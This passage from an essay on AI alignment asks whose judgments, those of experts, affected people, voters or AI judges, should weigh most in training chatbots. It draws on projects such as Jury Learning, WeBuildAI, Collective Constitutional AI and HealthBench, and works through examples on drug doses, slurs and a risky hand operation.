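as large as possible while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Here U_n is what person n can expect to gain or lose from the model, and w_n is her welfare weight. Suppose a new answer gives 90 users 5 units each and costs ten others 20 each. The total is +250, so an unlimited sum favours it. If nobody may lose more than 5 units on average, the model can give the new answer only a quarter of the time, and the total gain falls to 62.5. The limit protects the ten whether or not any of them ever becomes an annotator, but someone still has to know how much they lose.

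In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich argues that most decisions about AI don't need the kind of legitimacy that voting supplies, and that courts, regulators and elected governments already provide democratic control. Participation also takes time and money, which some people have more of than others, so it can add to the injustice it was meant to reduce. And participants can overlook moral problems as easily as experts can. He would rather make the public bodies that write and enforce rules more democratic.

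He argues persuasively against treating participation as a source of legitimacy. Formatting choices such as bullet points don't need a public vote, and surveying users doesn't make a company accountable to them. But his argument leaves the other reasons for asking people largely intact. A developer who wants to know whether patients understood an instruction has to ask them, regardless of who regulates the developer.

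### What projects have done

In practice, projects have chosen very different judges. They rarely separate the reasons for choosing them.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide whose views a classifier follows. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance twelve people of whom six are women, and the system draws many such juries and reports the typical verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The seats act as explicit weights, which is a real advance on a majority vote that hides them. But a practitioner may reserve four seats for Black jurors because the practitioner thinks Black jurors know better which comments are racist, or because the practitioner thinks they suffer most from those comments, and the jury's makeup doesn't show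 which reason applied.

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, built an algorithm to decide which charities should receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the food charity's staff each helped to build models of their own preferences, which the algorithm combined by vote. The participants also set each group's weight. They gave the largest share, nearly half, to the staff, who knew the whole operation, although the recipients had more at stake. That choice is defensible for judging which delivery will work but much harder to defend for judging who deserves the food, and the same weights had to cover both questions.

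For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They kept the principles that had support across groups with different opinions and trained a model on them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well at language and mathematics. Every participant's vote counted equally, regardless of how much the chatbot's behavior would affect them, and people outside the United States could not vote.

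Principles also leave a lot undecided. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constitution moves the problem of combining people's views to the level of principles, and someone still has to settle conflicts between them. Even if the public writes the principles, the annotators who label the examples decide what they mean in practice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Annotators who accept the same principles may prefer different replies, depending on whether they put accuracy, referral to experts or reducing the user's anxiety first.

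OpenAI deferred to experts when it built *HealthBench* (2025), a test of chatbots' answers about health. It recruited 262 physicians, who wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations and assigned points to each criterion. An AI model then checks which criteria an answer meets. This is a good way to catch a wrong dose. But the criteria also cover communication, which requires physicians to predict what patients will understand. A developer could check those predictions with patients.

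The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 separates "principals", whose instructions the model should act on, from other people whose interests it should take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. If a user's email might hurt a third party, the model should consider that person's interests but not take orders from them. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, ranks the company's own rules above businesses' instructions, and those above users' instructions. Both rankings put the company first, and neither depends on who knows most or has most at stake. These rankings for finished models mainly settle who is in charge, which is Estlund's question.

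### When the expert is an AI

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's account of the study, reports that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

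If the same advantage holds when the system compares chatbot answers, it deserves more epistemic weight on diagnosis than a physician does. The two-answer formula would give the wrong number, though. It turns 36% into a negative weight, as if physicians were worse than guessing. With K possible diagnoses, equally likely at the start, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight is

w = ln(p(K − 1)/(1 − p))

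With ten possible diagnoses, the system gets a weight of 3.78 and each physician gets 1.62. Two physicians who agree can't outweigh the system, but three can if their errors are independent. As with any AI judge, running the system three times would not triple its weight. The developer should also test the system on the labelling task itself, since diagnosing a case and spotting a flaw in someone else's paragraph are different skills.

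None of this gives the system a claim to speak for patients' interests, because it will not have the operation or live with the side effects. It might predict quite well what patients want, and a developer can measure that by comparing its predictions with the choices of patients it has no data on. Good predictions would justify giving it epistemic weight on what these patients would choose. The welfare weight would still belong to the patients, and if they disagreed with the prediction, the prediction would be wrong.

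Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet balanced conflicting principles quite differently from human annotators. Those models are now old, but the comparison is easy to repeat with a new one, and worth repeating. A judge can be excellent at diagnosis and still give too little weight, by patients' standards, to whether an answer frightens them.

### A dose, a slur and a risky treatment

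For a drug dose, the developer should follow the source that does best on test items about doses, which may be pharmacists, an AI judge or a weighted combination. The patient decides whether to take the medicine, and her large stake is a reason to demand more certainty before approving an answer. She may also know facts that the experts need, such as her weight or the other tablets she takes, so annotators should favour answers that ask for these facts.

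A slur raises one question about its meaning and another about policy. The people a word refers to determine whether it insults them, and whether it still does when they use it among themselves. Members of the group will often be the best judges of this, which the prediction test can confirm. If they are split, the developer should record the split. How the chatbot should handle the word is a policy question. It could refuse to print the word, print it when someone asks what it means, or print it freely in fiction. The group has a strong claim to extra welfare weight here, since its members bear most of the harm. Novelists, teachers and people who want to understand an insult they have just received also have interests, and some of them belong to the group.

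Advice on a risky treatment is the hardest case because the right answer differs from person to person. Suppose surgeons estimate that a hand operation relieves pain in 80% of patients and leaves 3% with lasting weakness. Two patients value relief equally, but one minds weakness much more than the other.

| Patient | Value of relief | Value of lasting weakness | Expected value of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
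| Retired teacher | +10 | −200 | 8 − 6 = +2 |
| Pianist | +10 | −400 | 8 − 12 = −4 |

The surgeons should supply the percentages, and on those, their judgment should prevail over that of a patient who has read something frightening online. But the surgeons have no special knowledge of what a weak hand would mean to a pianist. Former patients may know more about that than either the surgeons or the pianist because they have lived with the result, so their reports deserve epistemic weight.

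A vote can't produce good advice here, however the developer weights it. If 70% of patients resemble the teacher and all of them vote for their own interests, training with a weak penalty would make the model recommend the operation to almost everyone, including the pianist. It would be better to ask annotators to judge answers that state the odds, explain what weakness would involve and ask what the patient uses her hands for. Surgeons can check the odds, and patients can show whether they understood them by repeating them in their own words. The pianist may still choose the operation, against the arithmetic in the table. The model can point out the risk once more but should leave the decision to her.
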